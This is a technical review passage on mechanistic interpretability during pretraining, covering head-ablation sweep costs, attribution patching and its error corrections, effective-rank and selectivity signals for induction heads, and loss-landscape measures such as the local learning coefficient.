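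Floor effects matter especially in a sweep across pretraining. Before the onset, accuracy is near zero, so every head's measured effect is near zero too. At the onset, heads may seem to become important all at once only because the score can now fall. Xu's results for the larger models are also close to the floor. OLMo gave 20 correct answers out of 2,000 (1.00%) at baseline and one after the ablation.

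Selection can also exaggerate effects, because the top five of 144 noisy measurements will look large partly by luck. Huang guarded against this by choosing the heads on 100 examples and measuring them on another 100. The five chosen heads had an average effect of 0.412 nats on the new examples. Random sets of five averaged 0.029, and sets matched by layer averaged 0.051. None of the 1,000 draws in either control reached 0.412. However, these controls average the effects of removing heads one at a time, so they don't measure the effect of removing all five together.

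There is therefore good evidence that the heads matter for copying in this model, but it isn't clear that they specialise in it. They may do general work that copying depends on. Their effect on copying exceeded their effect on addition by 0.139 nats, and about 8% of random sets showed a difference at least as large. When Huang repeated the experiment with 500 examples per task, the difference shrank to 0.056 nats and about 27% of random sets matched it. Three of the five heads are also in the first layer, where no earlier head could have supplied the shifted key, so they can't be standard induction heads.

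### The cost of a sweep

*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) reports that the number of forward passes in a sweep is proportional to $nk$, for $n$ examples and $k$ components. To compare this with training compute, we can assume a model with one billion parameters and 128 heads, 300 billion training tokens, 154 checkpoints, and Xu's test of 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens.

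A common approximation is that a forward pass takes 2 floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter per token, one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about 6, because the backward pass that computes the gradients costs twice as much as the forward pass. Training therefore takes $6 \times 10^9 \times 3 \times 10^{11} = 1.8 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP. The test has 512,000 tokens, so running it once takes about $10^{15}$ FLOP. With $H$ heads, $C$ checkpoints and $N$ parameters, the cost of a single-head sweep as a share of training is

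$$\frac{2N \cdot H \cdot C \cdot T_{\text{test}}}{6N \cdot T_{\text{train}}} = \frac{128 \times 154 \times 512{,}000}{3 \times 300{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 1.1\%$$

where $T_{\text{test}}$ and $T_{\text{train}}$ are the numbers of tokens in the test and in training. The parameter count cancels, so a larger model does not cost proportionally more to sweep unless it also has more heads.

Ablating all $128 \times 127 / 2 = 8{,}128$ pairs of heads takes about 71% as much compute as training. A fingerprint, which reads a pattern from the heads without removing any, needs only one pass per checkpoint, or about 0.009% of training compute.

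These figures are for one capability. A different capability usually needs different test data, so the sweep has to start again.

| Capabilities tested | One fingerprint pass per checkpoint | Every head | Every pair of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009% | 1.1% | 71% |
| 10 | 0.09% | 11% | 7 times the training run |
| 100 | 0.9% | 112% | 71 times the training run |

Anyone with enough compute for the training run can also run a single-head sweep for one capability, but sweeping for dozens of capabilities takes an unreasonable amount. Ablating pairs of heads takes a lot of compute even for one capability. With 256 heads, the number in OLMo 1B, the single-head sweep would take twice as much compute and the pairs four times as much. Each random control group adds one more run of the test per checkpoint.

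Testing on 200 sequences would cut every figure in the table by a factor of ten, but at a baseline accuracy of 1% only about two answers would be correct, so the researcher would have to measure log-probability instead of accuracy. Sweeping ten checkpoints around a known onset, instead of all 154, would reduce the compute for the single-head test to 0.07% of training compute.

Heads are also among the larger components a researcher might ablate. Kramár and colleagues calculate that Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, has 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and token position on a 1,024-token prompt. An exact sweep would need a separate forward pass for each combination.

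### Attribution patching

Attribution patching estimates all these effects from a few passes. Let $M(a)$ be the score as a function of one head's output $a$, with everything else about the prompt held fixed. On the contrasting prompt the head's output is $a + \delta$. The exact effect of patching is

$$\Delta = M(a+\delta) - M(a)$$

A Taylor expansion around $a$ gives

$$M(a+\delta) = M(a) + \nabla_a M \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \dots$$

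where $\nabla_a M$ is the gradient, the rate at which the score changes with each number in $a$, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient itself changes. Dropping everything after the gradient term leaves the first-order estimate:

$$\Delta \approx \nabla_a M \cdot \delta$$

To estimate zero ablation instead, one sets $\delta = -a$.

Using the gradient saves compute because one backward pass calculates it for every component at once. Kramár and colleagues count two forward passes, one for each prompt, and one backward pass. Together these take about as much compute as four forward passes per checkpoint, compared with 128 for the exact sweep. In the worked example, this reduces the compute needed per capability from 1.1% to about 0.035% of training compute.

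The sweep of pairs is still needed because the estimate is first-order, so it treats the effect of changing two heads as the sum of their separate effects. Two redundant heads have separate effects near zero but a large joint effect, and the difference comes from higher-order terms that the estimate leaves out.

#### Where the estimate fails

Kramár and colleagues describe two ways the method can miss important components, one of which is saturated attention. When a head already gives nearly all its attention to one token, a small change in its query or key has almost no effect, so the gradient is close to zero, but a large change may still redirect the attention completely. Suppose an attention weight is $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, with $s = 6$ on the original prompt and $s = -2$ on the contrasting one. The weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, a change of −0.88. The gradient at $s = 6$ is about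 0.0025, so the linear estimate of the change is −0.02, too small by a factor of more than 40.

This could distort measurements taken during pretraining. A previous-token head contributes to induction through the induction head's key. As the induction head's attention sharpens, the gradient through that key shrinks, so the estimated importance of the previous-token head might fall just as the model comes to depend on it. Kramár and colleagues correct for this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the linear approximation only for the rest of the network. The correction takes less compute than two additional forward passes.

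The other failure comes from effects that nearly cancel. If a component raises the score by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, its true effect is 1. Overestimating the indirect part by 10% would make the estimate 0.1. To reduce the problem, Kramár and colleagues block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates, which requires an extra backward pass for each layer.

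The estimates can also be too large. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compares estimated and exact effects for connections between components and finds a weak correlation ($R^2 = 0.27$), with estimates about twice the true effects on average. Agreement also varies with the model. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) finds no significant correlation ($r = 0.089$) in π0.5, a model that controls robots from images and written instructions.

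In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) found that the error for the five most important components ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread of true effects across 14 combinations of model and task. One head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by the estimate. They trace most of the error to how the rest of the network responds to the change, and correct it by adding the second-order term $\frac{1}{2}\delta^{\top}H\delta$.

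The correction usually helps. On indirect object identification in GPT-2, it reduced the error from 18% to 12%, and to 3% when Zhang and Wang divided the change into five smaller steps. In Pythia 410M, the change was too large for a single correction, which raised the error from 22% to 47%, but five steps reduced it to 18%. The correction is hard to justify for whole heads, however, because it takes one forward and two backward passes per head, while exact ablation takes one forward pass.

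#### The newest correction

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, October 2026) describes GUIDED-AP, a method that uses its budget for exact measurements instead. The researchers noticed that, on a given prompt, the errors of many components have the same sign. GUIDED-AP therefore measures a small, varied sample of components exactly and shifts all the unmeasured estimates by the sample's median error. It uses the rest of the budget to measure the components with the largest estimates.

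On neurons in Gemma-2-9B, this correction reduced the average error by 17% to 26% across three tasks, compared with spending the same running time only on checking the largest estimates, which is already a strong method. In a smaller comparison on the same model, it also had a lower error than the second-order corrections. On models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, it reduced the error by 11% to 24%. But both the correction and checking only the largest estimates found nearly all of the ten most important neurons, so the correction helps more with estimating the size of effects than with identifying the top components.

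A second version learns each component's typical error from some prompts and applies it to others. Zhang and colleagues tested it on attention heads in two models. It reduced the error in average effects on factual completion by 75% to 79%, but on indirect object identification it increased the error by 52% in one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B. They attribute this failure to having selected the heads to measure by the size of their estimates.

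GUIDED-AP is the best current choice for estimating the effects of thousands of neurons on a single prompt. It is less useful for 128 heads, where a researcher can estimate the effect of every head and then ablate the top ten exactly. In the worked example, this would take about 0.12% of training compute per capability, roughly a ninth of the full sweep, but it would miss important heads with small estimates. Kramár and colleagues suggest patching random subsets of the remaining components to bound the size of those missed effects. Zhang and colleagues tested only finished models, so it is unknown whether an error learned at one checkpoint would still apply at the next.

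## Fingerprints read from attention heads

The most complete recipe for reading fingerprints from attention heads comes from Xu's *Spectral Probe-Circuits* and has three steps:

1. Measure how varied each head's output is across many test inputs, and follow that number through training.
2. Check which heads attend to the positions that the ability needs.
3. Ablate the heads that pass, with random heads from the same layers as a control.

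The first two steps share one pass over the test data per checkpoint, and the third applies to only a handful of heads. The pass accounts for nearly all of the compute. In a model with 124 million parameters, it takes about $10^{14}$ FLOP, and the first step adds a few billion.

### The effective rank of a head

For the first step, the researcher runs $N$ test inputs (2,000 in Xu's experiments) and records a head's output vector at the position where the model has to answer. These vectors form the rows of a matrix. A singular value decomposition splits the matrix into perpendicular directions and assigns each one a singular value $\sigma_i$, which measures how much of the output lies along it. Squaring the singular values and dividing by their total gives each direction's share $p_i$, and the effective rank follows from the shares:

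$$p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}, \qquad \text{effective rank} = \exp(H(p)), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

If one direction accounts for the whole total, the entropy $H$ is zero and the effective rank is 1. If $r$ directions share the total equally, the effective rank is $r$.

Xu calls this quantity the participation ratio, but that name normally means $1/\sum_i p_i^2$. The two agree only when the shares are equal. For shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.325, so the effective rank is $e^{0.325} = 1.38$, whereas the usual participation ratio is $1/(0.81 + 0.01) = 1.22$. Comparing new measurements with Xu's requires the exponential version.

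A head's effective rank rises when it begins to respond to content. Suppose each test input mentions one of four secret codes and ends with the same question. A head that always attends to the last word of the question copies the same vector every time, so its effective rank is 1. If it attends to the code instead, it copies one of four vectors, and its effective rank is 4 if these are perpendicular, equally long and equally common. A steady shift of attention from the last word to the code can look like a jump because the effective rank rises unevenly. If the last word's vector has the same length as the other four and is perpendicular to them, the effective rank is only 1.26 when a fifth of the attention goes to the code, and 2.9 when half of it does.

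However, high effective rank doesn't always mean that a head's attention depends on content. In sequences of random tokens, each position holds a different token from one sequence to the next. A head that always attends to the previous token therefore copies something new from each sequence, so its effective rank is high even though it always attends to the same position. This fits Xu's results on random sequences in the 124-million-parameter model. Of the 30 heads that ranked highest by this signal, 14 attended to the current token, nine attended to the previous token, and only five were induction heads. The signal is more specific on a test like the one with the secret codes, because the words just before the answer never change.

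Untrained heads can also have a high effective rank. In Pythia, heads in the first layer start with an effective rank of about 60 and end between 2 and 30. Xu attributes the high starting value to random attention, which spreads over all positions. The scale also depends on the architecture, since the effective rank can't exceed the length of the head's output vector. For example, 24 is high for a head with 32 outputs but modest for one with 256.

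### From a curve to a ranking

To rank heads by their whole history, Xu adds up the effective rank over the checkpoints $t$ of a run:

$$I = \sum_t \max(\text{effective rank}_t - 1,\, 0)\cdot \Delta \log(\text{tokens}_t)$$

A head with constant output adds nothing to its integral. A head that stays at an effective rank of 11 adds $10 \times \ln 2 \approx 6.9$ each time the number of training tokens doubles. The integral therefore tends to be larger for heads whose output stays varied for a long time than for heads whose effective rank peaks briefly.

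Xu's cut-off for negative values never applies, because an effective rank is never below 1. It therefore can't prevent the noise of untrained heads from dominating the sum, although Xu writes that it does. The logarithm also gives early training a lot of weight. In Pythia, the first 512 steps contain nine doublings and the remaining 142,488 steps about eight, so a head whose effective rank starts at 60 can accumulate a large total before it collapses. Xu reports that the integral still ranks these heads lower than a simpler measure, the difference between a head's highest and lowest effective rank, does.

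Xu compared nine ways of ranking heads on the 124-million-parameter model and scored each by the share of its top 30 heads that had a recognisable attention pattern. The integral scored 97% and the simple difference 93%, a gap of one head, but elsewhere in the paper Xu reports the integral's score as 28 of 30, or 93%. The choice between the two matters more in Pythia, where many heads start high.

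### The secret-code experiment

The best evidence for effective rank comes from the 51-million-parameter model with four partly redundant heads. Xu trained it on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, with a retrieval task mixed in. In this task, a passage contains "The secret code is" followed by one of 512 codewords, and the model has to recall the codeword after reading other text. The model has eight layers of 16 heads, and each head's output has 32 numbers. Xu trained it with six seeds and studied one run, s42, in the most detail.

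Between steps 400 and 800, the effective rank of the four heads, all in the first layer, rose from about 2 to about 22. The next-highest head reached 14.6, and no other head in the model changed by 10 or more. Xu then ablated the four heads at step 4,000, when the model answered 84.3% of the questions correctly.

| First-layer head | Lowest effective rank (step) | Highest (step) | Accuracy without this head |
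|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 (400) | 21.7 (900) | 83.1% |
| 6 | 2.5 (400) | 24.7 (800) | 80.7% |
| 14 | 1.6 (400) | 24.4 (800) | 77.2% |
| 15 | 2.7 (400) | 24.1 (1,000) | 59.6% |

Removing all four heads cut accuracy to 15.1%, while removing four other heads from the same layer left it at 84.7%. Removing the entire layer cut it only slightly further, to 12.9%. A researcher removing one head at a time would have found head 15 and probably head 14, but could easily have dismissed head 3. Effective rank flagged all four at once because it doesn't depend on whether other heads can compensate for a missing one.

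The four heads seem to do little else that is unique in their layer. Removing them raised the loss on ordinary text from 1.71 to 1.82 nats, about as much as removing the control group did (1.80). Removing the whole layer raised it to 3.96. Without the four heads, the model was still correct 15% of the time, far more than the one in 512 expected from guessing, and the ablations don't show how.

The experiment gives less support to the idea that effective rank rises before the ability appears. The four heads' effective rank was lowest at step 400, when accuracy had just reached 5%, and the two then rose together. It is hard to tell how closely they tracked each other, because Xu gives the accuracy at step 800 as 50% in one place and 98% in another. A caption also gives the ablation results at step 4,000 as about 96% and 20% instead of 84% and 15%, though the conclusion would be the same.

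Xu emphasises that the method found these heads without labels. The calculation uses none, but the researcher had to know at which position to read the outputs, and the search covered steps 200 to 1,000 because the ability emerged there. Someone watching a run for an unknown ability would know neither the position nor the steps. Xu also selected the heads by the difference between their highest and lowest effective rank, so the experiment doesn't test the integral. In the other five runs, the signal picked out different heads each time, and in one of them, s271, it missed some that mattered.

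### Selectivity and its missing baseline

The second step asks where a head attends. For each head, Xu measures the attention from the answering position to six kinds of target:

- the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token (induction)
- the previous token
- an earlier copy of the current token
- the first token
- the current token itself
- the tokens two to five places back

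Selectivity is the attention to a target divided by a baseline. The paper defines the baseline as uniform attention over the remaining positions:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\text{attention to the target}}{1/(T-k)}$$

for $T$ tokens of context and $k$ target positions. Xu admits a head to the induction circuit if its selectivity is at least 50. With 256 tokens and one target, the baseline is $1/255 \approx 0.0039$, so a selectivity of 50 means that about 0.20 of the head's attention goes to the target.

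This formula can't have produced the published values. Attention to the target can't exceed 1, so selectivity can't exceed 255. Yet Xu reports a selectivity of 27,776 for a previous-token head in the 124-million-parameter model, 81,792 for one in Pythia 160M, and about 100 million for one in Pythia 1B.

The code probably divides by the head's measured attention to other positions. For the secret-code experiment, Xu lists this value for every head and calculates the ratios from it. Xu also switched to 32-bit numbers for early Pythia checkpoints because the baseline became too small for 16-bit numbers to represent, which would not happen with a fixed baseline of 1/255. If the rest of the attention is spread evenly over the other 255 positions, the two definitions compare as follows.

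| Attention to the target | Selectivity, fixed baseline | Selectivity, measured baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 26 | 28 |
| 0.16 | 41 | 49 |
| 0.20 | 51 | 64 |
| 0.50 | 128 | 255 |
| 0.99 | 252 | 25,245 |

Using a measured baseline slightly lowers the share of attention that corresponds to the 50-fold threshold, from 0.20 to about 0.16. The two definitions give very different scores for very sharp heads, because the measured baseline approaches zero. The 27,776-fold head needs only 99.1% of its attention on the previous token to reach that score.

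Which positions count as "other" matters more, and the paper doesn't specify this. For example, an attention sink might give 0.94 of its attention to the first token, 0.05 to the induction target and 0.01 to everything else. If the baseline includes the first token, the head's selectivity for induction is about 13 and it fails the test, but without that token the selectivity is about 1,270 and the head looks like one of the best induction heads in the model. Since most heads in the larger models are sinks, anyone who reuses the threshold has to define the baseline first.

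Averages of such a ratio are not very informative. In the comparison of ranking methods, the five heads ranked highest by the integral have a mean selectivity of 5,791, compared with 155 for the five ranked highest by the simple difference. However, a single head with a selectivity of 27,776 accounts for 96% of the total for the integral's five heads.

The threshold also depends on the length of the test sequences. At 1,024 tokens, a selectivity of 50 requires only about 0.05 of the attention, so the length has to stay the same across checkpoints and models.

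### Choosing a threshold

Xu derived the selectivity threshold of 50 from Pythia 410M, where removing every head above it reduced induction accuracy to zero. In tests of five thresholds on the three larger models, the right value varied. In OLMo 1B, removing the two heads with a selectivity above 100 produces nearly the whole effect, and also removing weaker heads changes nothing. In OLMoE, thresholds of 30 and 50 select the same four heads. In Pythia 1B, removing the three heads above 50 leaves 0.25% accuracy, and removing the six above 30 leaves 0.05%. Accuracy falls to zero only when all 11 heads above 10 are removed.

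A threshold of 50 is thus reasonable for induction in these models, but it can fail on other tasks. In the secret-code experiment, the four important heads had selectivities of 42, 43, 76 and 95 for the codeword, while no other head in the layer exceeded 18. A threshold of 30 would have separated the two groups, but a threshold of 50 would have missed two of the four important heads. Even the strongest of the four gave the codeword only 27% of its attention and the rest to other parts of the passage, so the surrounding text may account for some of the variety in these heads' outputs.

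One way to use the scores is to label each head with the pattern for which it has the highest selectivity, provided that it reaches 30. The other is to screen every head for one pattern and ignore its other scores. Screening is safer in models with many attention sinks, because a head can be mainly a sink and still matter for induction. One head in Pythia 410M scores 287 for the first token and 124 for induction, so it would be labeled only as a sink, but removing it alone halves the model's accuracy on induction.

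Xu checked how stable the scores are. When Xu classified heads at five positions in the sequence instead of one, 78% of the previous-token labels and 79% of the labels for attention to the current token stayed the same. When the 124-million-parameter model continued training on a different collection of English web text, the same five heads passed the induction screen before and after, though this second phase was short and the two collections are similar. Xu also tested whether random sequences identify heads that matter for real text. In OLMoE, removing the four selected heads reduced accuracy on repeated words in web text 7.5 times as much as removing random heads from the same layers.

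For tasks other than induction, the researcher has to guess which positions matter. For indirect object identification, Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, divides a head's attention to the right name (Mary) by its attention to the wrong one (John). The strongest head scores 19.9 in Pythia 1B, 4.3 in OLMo 1B and 7.7 in OLMoE. This ratio is on a different scale from induction selectivity, so a threshold of 50 would exclude every head. The kind of attention that identifies the heads that matter also varies between models, so the third step is still necessary.

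### The noise floor during training

A head can attend to the induction target by chance. To measure how often, Xu calculated the selectivity of heads in Pythia 1B for a randomly chosen position instead of the correct one, with 500 draws at each of five checkpoints. The table shows the 99th percentile of the random scores, and the highest scores for random and correct positions.

| Step | 99% of random scores below | Highest random score | Highest real score |
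|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 7 | 125 |
| 5,000 | 1.9 | 256 | 178 |
| 20,000 | 2.1 | 74 | 192 |
| 80,000 | 1.5 | 768 | 152 |
| 143,000 | 2.0 | 482 | 182 |

The 99% level barely changes between checkpoints, so a researcher doesn't need a new threshold for each one. But the highest random score varies a hundredfold and exceeds every real score at three of the five checkpoints, so one high score is weak evidence. Xu attributes these extreme random scores to heads with very concentrated attention, when the position drawn happens to be the one they attend to most.

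The stability is less useful for monitoring than it looks, because the first checkpoint, at step 1,000, comes after the onset of induction. At least one head already scored 125 by then. The measurements don't cover the noise before that checkpoint, which matters most for a probe meant to catch induction as it forms.

The same noise floor helps estimate how many heads are specialised. Xu claims that the share is 17–19% in three models from 124 to 410 million parameters, counting the top-ranked heads that fit one of the six patterns. But Xu checked only the top 30 of 144 heads in two models and the top 80 of 384 in the third, which is 20.8% in each case. Since most of these heads fit a pattern, the result had to be somewhat below 20.8%. Counting heads above the noise floor gives about 18% in Pythia 160M and 410M but between 4.7% and 27.3% in the three larger models, so there is little reason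 to expect a fixed share in a new model.

### One head in Pythia 1B

Head L4H4 (layer 4, head 4, counting from zero) is the strongest induction head in the fully trained Pythia 1B. Xu tracked both of its scores through training.

| Training tokens (billions) | Effective rank | Induction selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.134 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| 0.54 | 27.4 | 0.2 |
| 1.07 | 13.2 | 3.9 |
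| 6.3 | 48.1 | 171.8 |
| 21 | 35.6 | 150.7 |
| 80 | 26.4 | 147.9 |
| 300 | 28.3 | 181.6 |

L4H4's effective rank is already high by 0.54 billion tokens, while its selectivity first exceeds 50 at the 6.3-billion-token checkpoint. Xu describes this as a lead of about 12 times in tokens. However, the head's selectivity was not measured between 1.07 and 6.3 billion tokens, so it could have crossed the threshold anywhere in that range. The head that scored 125 at step 1,000, or 2.1 billion tokens, may well have been L4H4. If it was, L4H4's selectivity crossed the threshold at two to four times the token count at which its effective rank was first measured as high.

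The first jump's connection to induction is also unclear. At 0.54 billion tokens, the head's selectivity was 0.2, so it attended less to the induction target than to an average position. It must have been copying something else that varied between sequences. The effective rank then fell by half before rising again. The early jump shows that the head had begun to produce varied outputs, but no one could have known from that jump alone that the head would end up doing induction.

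Xu reports the same order for all ten induction heads in the three finished models, with a lead of one or two checkpoints. This can't be true of every OLMoE head, because at least one of the model's final induction heads already passes the screen at 20 billion tokens. That is the first published checkpoint, so no earlier measurement could show the head's effective rank rising. Xu also doesn't define what counts as an elevated effective rank. Most importantly, the ten heads were chosen because they became induction heads. Judging the signal as a warning requires knowing how many other heads show a similar jump but never do induction. There are probably many, since sinks and general-purpose heads in the first two layers also have high effective rank.

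For previous-token heads, effective rank rises at the same checkpoint as selectivity, so it gives no advance warning. Their effective rank also doesn't rise before that of induction heads, although previous-token heads are expected to form first. In the 124-million-parameter model, Xu recorded when each head's effective rank first passed 15. The five induction heads passed it between steps 800 and 1,000, and the nine previous-token heads between steps 800 and 4,600, about 700 steps later on average. This doesn't contradict the standard account, in which one early previous-token head may be enough for induction heads to form.

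### Finding the final circuit early

A more practical use of selectivity than advance warning is to identify early the heads that will still matter at the end of training. Xu took the induction heads of each finished model and checked when the screen first picked them out.

| Model | Heads in the final circuit | Two thirds found by | Share of training | All found by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 3 | 6 billion tokens | 2.0% | 80 billion |
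| OLMo 1B | 3 | 10 billion | 0.3% | 3,048 billion |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4 | 41 billion | 0.8% | 1,677 billion |

Two thirds of the circuit means two of three heads in Pythia and OLMo. In OLMoE, two thirds of four heads isn't a whole number, and Xu doesn't make clear whether the screen had found only two of them. The percentages look impressive partly because the training runs are long. OLMo reached the milestone after more tokens than Pythia, but at a smaller share of training, because it trained on ten times as much data.

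A researcher could thus run the screen after a few per cent of training and begin detailed work on the heads it finds, some of which will probably last. But an early screen can't identify the full final circuit, because some heads drop out later in training and others join. In OLMo, the last head passes the screen only at the final checkpoint.

The dates for the first third of the circuit are less reliable. Xu gives 0.5 billion tokens for Pythia and 2 billion for OLMo, but states elsewhere that no head passes the screen before about 6 billion tokens in Pythia and 10 billion in OLMo. This conflict doesn't affect the dates for two thirds of the circuit.

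### Simpler scores

Researchers who only want to follow induction can skip both effective rank and the baseline and record the attention itself. The test input is a random sequence of $L$ tokens followed by the same sequence again. If $\alpha_{i,j}$ is a head's attention from position $i$ to position $j$, its prefix-matching score is

$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=L+1}^{2L} \alpha_{i,\,i-L+1}$$

The token at position $i$ in the second copy also occurs at position $i-L$, and the token that followed it there is at $i-L+1$. In A B C D A B C D, the score averages the attention from the second A to the first B, from the second B to the first C, and so on. The previous-token score is the average of $\alpha_{i,i-1}$ over all positions from the second onward, and it can be measured on any text.

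Both scores lie between 0 and 1, so no single head can dominate an average, and there is no baseline to define. A perfect head scores 1. A head that attends evenly to every available position scores about 0.005 for prefix matching if $L$ is 128, but 0.16 if $L$ is 4, so the repeated sequence should be long. Yin and Steinhardt (2025) plot an induction measure over training steps and compare removing induction heads with removing random ones in Pythia 6.9B, which is larger than any Pythia model in Xu's experiments.

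These scores are the better default for tracking one known ability. Selectivity is more useful for comparing several attention patterns in the same head, and effective rank is more useful for abilities whose attention pattern is still unknown. Howe's induction measure works on the same principle as the prefix-matching score, and it falls in Pythia-70m. A weakness of such scores is that a drop doesn't show whether the model lost the ability or moved it elsewhere.

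All scores based on attention patterns also check only whether an induction head attends to the right token, not whether it raises that token's probability. *Some common confusion about induction heads*, a blog post based on research at Redwood Research, distinguishes the mechanism found in two-layer models from the behaviour on repeated random tokens that people use to identify induction heads in larger models, and the two don't necessarily pick out the same heads.

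The post describes a test of how much the behavioural definition misses, which replaces the distant part of a head's input with text from an unrelated passage and measures how much the model's loss increases. In GPT-2 small, some heads depended heavily on distant text despite low induction scores. They may perform a kind of induction that appears only in natural text, or they may do something else. A low score on random tokens is therefore not enough to exclude a head from further study.

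## Signals from the geometry of the whole network

Selectivity doesn't help detect an ability whose attention pattern is unknown, so some researchers measure properties of the whole network instead. Some of these measures describe how varied the model's activations are, and others describe the loss surface, meaning how the loss changes when the weights move slightly. Billa compared five such measures on the small algorithmic tasks.

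RankMe measures the effective rank of activations. Billa computes it from the singular values $\sigma_i$ of the final layer's activations on 200 examples of a task. The formula is the same as for the effective rank of a single head, except that each direction's share, $\sigma_i / \sum_j \sigma_j$, uses the singular values rather than their squares.

Singular values of 3 and 1 give shares of 0.75 and 0.25 and a RankMe of 1.75. Squaring the singular values first gives shares of 0.9 and 0.1 and an effective rank of 1.38. RankMe gives weak directions more influence, so its values aren't comparable with Xu's.

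Two other measures use gradients. The Fisher effective rank takes the gradient of the loss on each of 200 examples and roughly counts the different directions in which the examples push the weights. The gradient covariance rank does much the same for batches of training data, but Billa computes it only on the first 50,000 weights. The fourth measure is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. This eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss surface in the direction where it curves upward most sharply.

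### The local learning coefficient

The fifth measure describes how fast the region of low loss around a set of weights shrinks as the tolerated loss goes down. Suppose a model has one weight $w$, whose best value is zero. If the loss is $w^2$, the values with a loss below $\epsilon$ lie within $\epsilon^{1/2}$ of zero. If the loss is $w^4$, they lie within $\epsilon^{1/4}$. Dividing $\epsilon$ by 10,000 makes the interval 100 times narrower for $w^2$ but only 10 times narrower for $w^4$. The exponent is the local learning coefficient, so it is 1/2 for $w^2$ and 1/4 for $w^4$. With many weights, the volume of the region follows

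$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\,(\log 1/\epsilon)^{m-1}$$

where $\lambda$ is the coefficient and $c$ and $m$ are constants. A weight with no effect on the loss adds nothing to $\lambda$, so the coefficient works somewhat like a count of the weights in use. Steepness makes no difference, since $w^2$ and $100w^2$ both give 1/2. The Hessian, on the other hand, registers steepness but can't distinguish $w^4$ from a completely flat direction, because both have a second derivative of zero.

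Nobody can compute this volume for a real network. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimate the coefficient by sampling. From the checkpoint's weights $w^*$, they take small gradient steps with random noise added and a pull back toward $w^*$, and they record the loss along the way. The estimate is

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big[\,\text{average of } \ell(w) - \ell(w^*)\,\big]$$

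where $\ell$ is the loss, $n$ the number of examples and $\beta$ a setting for how strongly the loss steers the walk. A further setting, $\gamma$, is the strength of the pull. If the weights can move in many directions without harm, the loss stays low along the walk and the estimate is low.

The settings affect what the estimate measures. In a direction where the loss is $\frac{1}{2}hw^2$, the walk settles to a variance of $1/(n\beta h + \gamma)$, so that direction contributes

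$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{n\beta h}{n\beta h + \gamma}$$

This is close to the correct value of 1/2 if $n\beta h$ is much larger than $\gamma$. If $\gamma$ is much larger, the contribution is nearly proportional to the curvature $h$, which should not affect the coefficient. Hoogland and colleagues advise keeping $\gamma$ as small as possible without letting the walk escape to a better minimum, and keeping $\beta$ no greater than $1/\log n$.

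### Stages in a small language model

Hoogland and colleagues estimated the coefficient throughout the training of a two-layer, attention-only model with about 3 million parameters. They smoothed the curve and placed a boundary wherever it levelled off, which divided the run into five stages. Then they looked for changes in the model that matched these stages.

| Stage | Training steps | What the model learned |
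|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–900 | To predict the next token from the current one |
| 2 | 900–6,500 | Common short phrases and the use of position |
| 3 | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads |
| 4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads and in-context learning |
| 5 | after 17,000 | Nothing that they could identify |

The boundaries agree well with the standard account of induction, although the calculation used no knowledge of heads or tasks. Runs with other seeds gave similar divisions. The theory behind the coefficient doesn't explain why it fell during stage 3. Another measurement gave an early sign of the future circuit in stage 2, when its heads began to read from and write to the same part of the residual stream before their attention patterns changed.

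In a second experiment, Hoogland and colleagues trained a transformer with about 50,000 parameters to fit straight-line relationships from examples in its input. Between steps 40,000 and 320,000, the coefficient fell while the model's predictions kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. The average loss did not reveal this decline, so the coefficient can add information to ordinary tests. Hessian statistics showed no clear stage boundaries in this experiment.

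The method takes a lot of compute for a probe. Analysing all checkpoints of the 3-million-parameter language model took about 200 hours on one A100, a data-centre GPU, although a reduced version for the additional runs took about two hours on a TPU (Google's AI chip). The method also identifies plateaus only in hindsight, after the curve has left them.

### Which measures moved before the onset

Billa provides a much larger test of timing, with 120 onsets, but counts them as only about 40 independent observations. The three difficulty levels of a task aren't independent, and models of similar size tend to learn alike.

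Billa correlated each measure's changes between consecutive checkpoints with the changes in the model's performance, shifting one series against the other by up to 20 checkpoints in either direction. A measure counted as a precursor if its strongest correlation exceeded 0.3 in absolute value and occurred when its changes preceded those in performance. The computing requirements below are for one checkpoint of the smallest model, which has 405,000 parameters.

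| Measure | Seconds | Share of cases in which it came first |
|---|---|---|
| RankMe | 1 | 86% |
| Fisher effective rank | 85 | about 62% |
| Gradient covariance rank | 15 | about 50% |
| Largest Hessian eigenvalue | 30 | 17% |
| Local learning coefficient | 11 | 0 of 24 |

The measure that needs the least compute did best, but the ranking of the others is doubtful. Billa labels all five rates as results from the smallest model, but an appendix attributes the Hessian's 17% to Pythia checkpoints, and the list of computing time includes Hessian and gradient covariance runs only for Pythia. A rate near 50% also means little without a baseline, because the strongest correlation would fall on the early side about half the time if its shift were random. Billa reports no rates for shuffled data.

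RankMe's rate depends heavily on model size and task difficulty. Hard tasks are those that take more than 1,000 steps to learn: addition, modular arithmetic, sorting and multiplication.

| Parameters | All tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 405,000 | 86% | 100% |
| 1.8 million | 87.5% | 100% |
| 7.4 million | 37.5% | 75% |
| 25.2 million | 25% | 75% |

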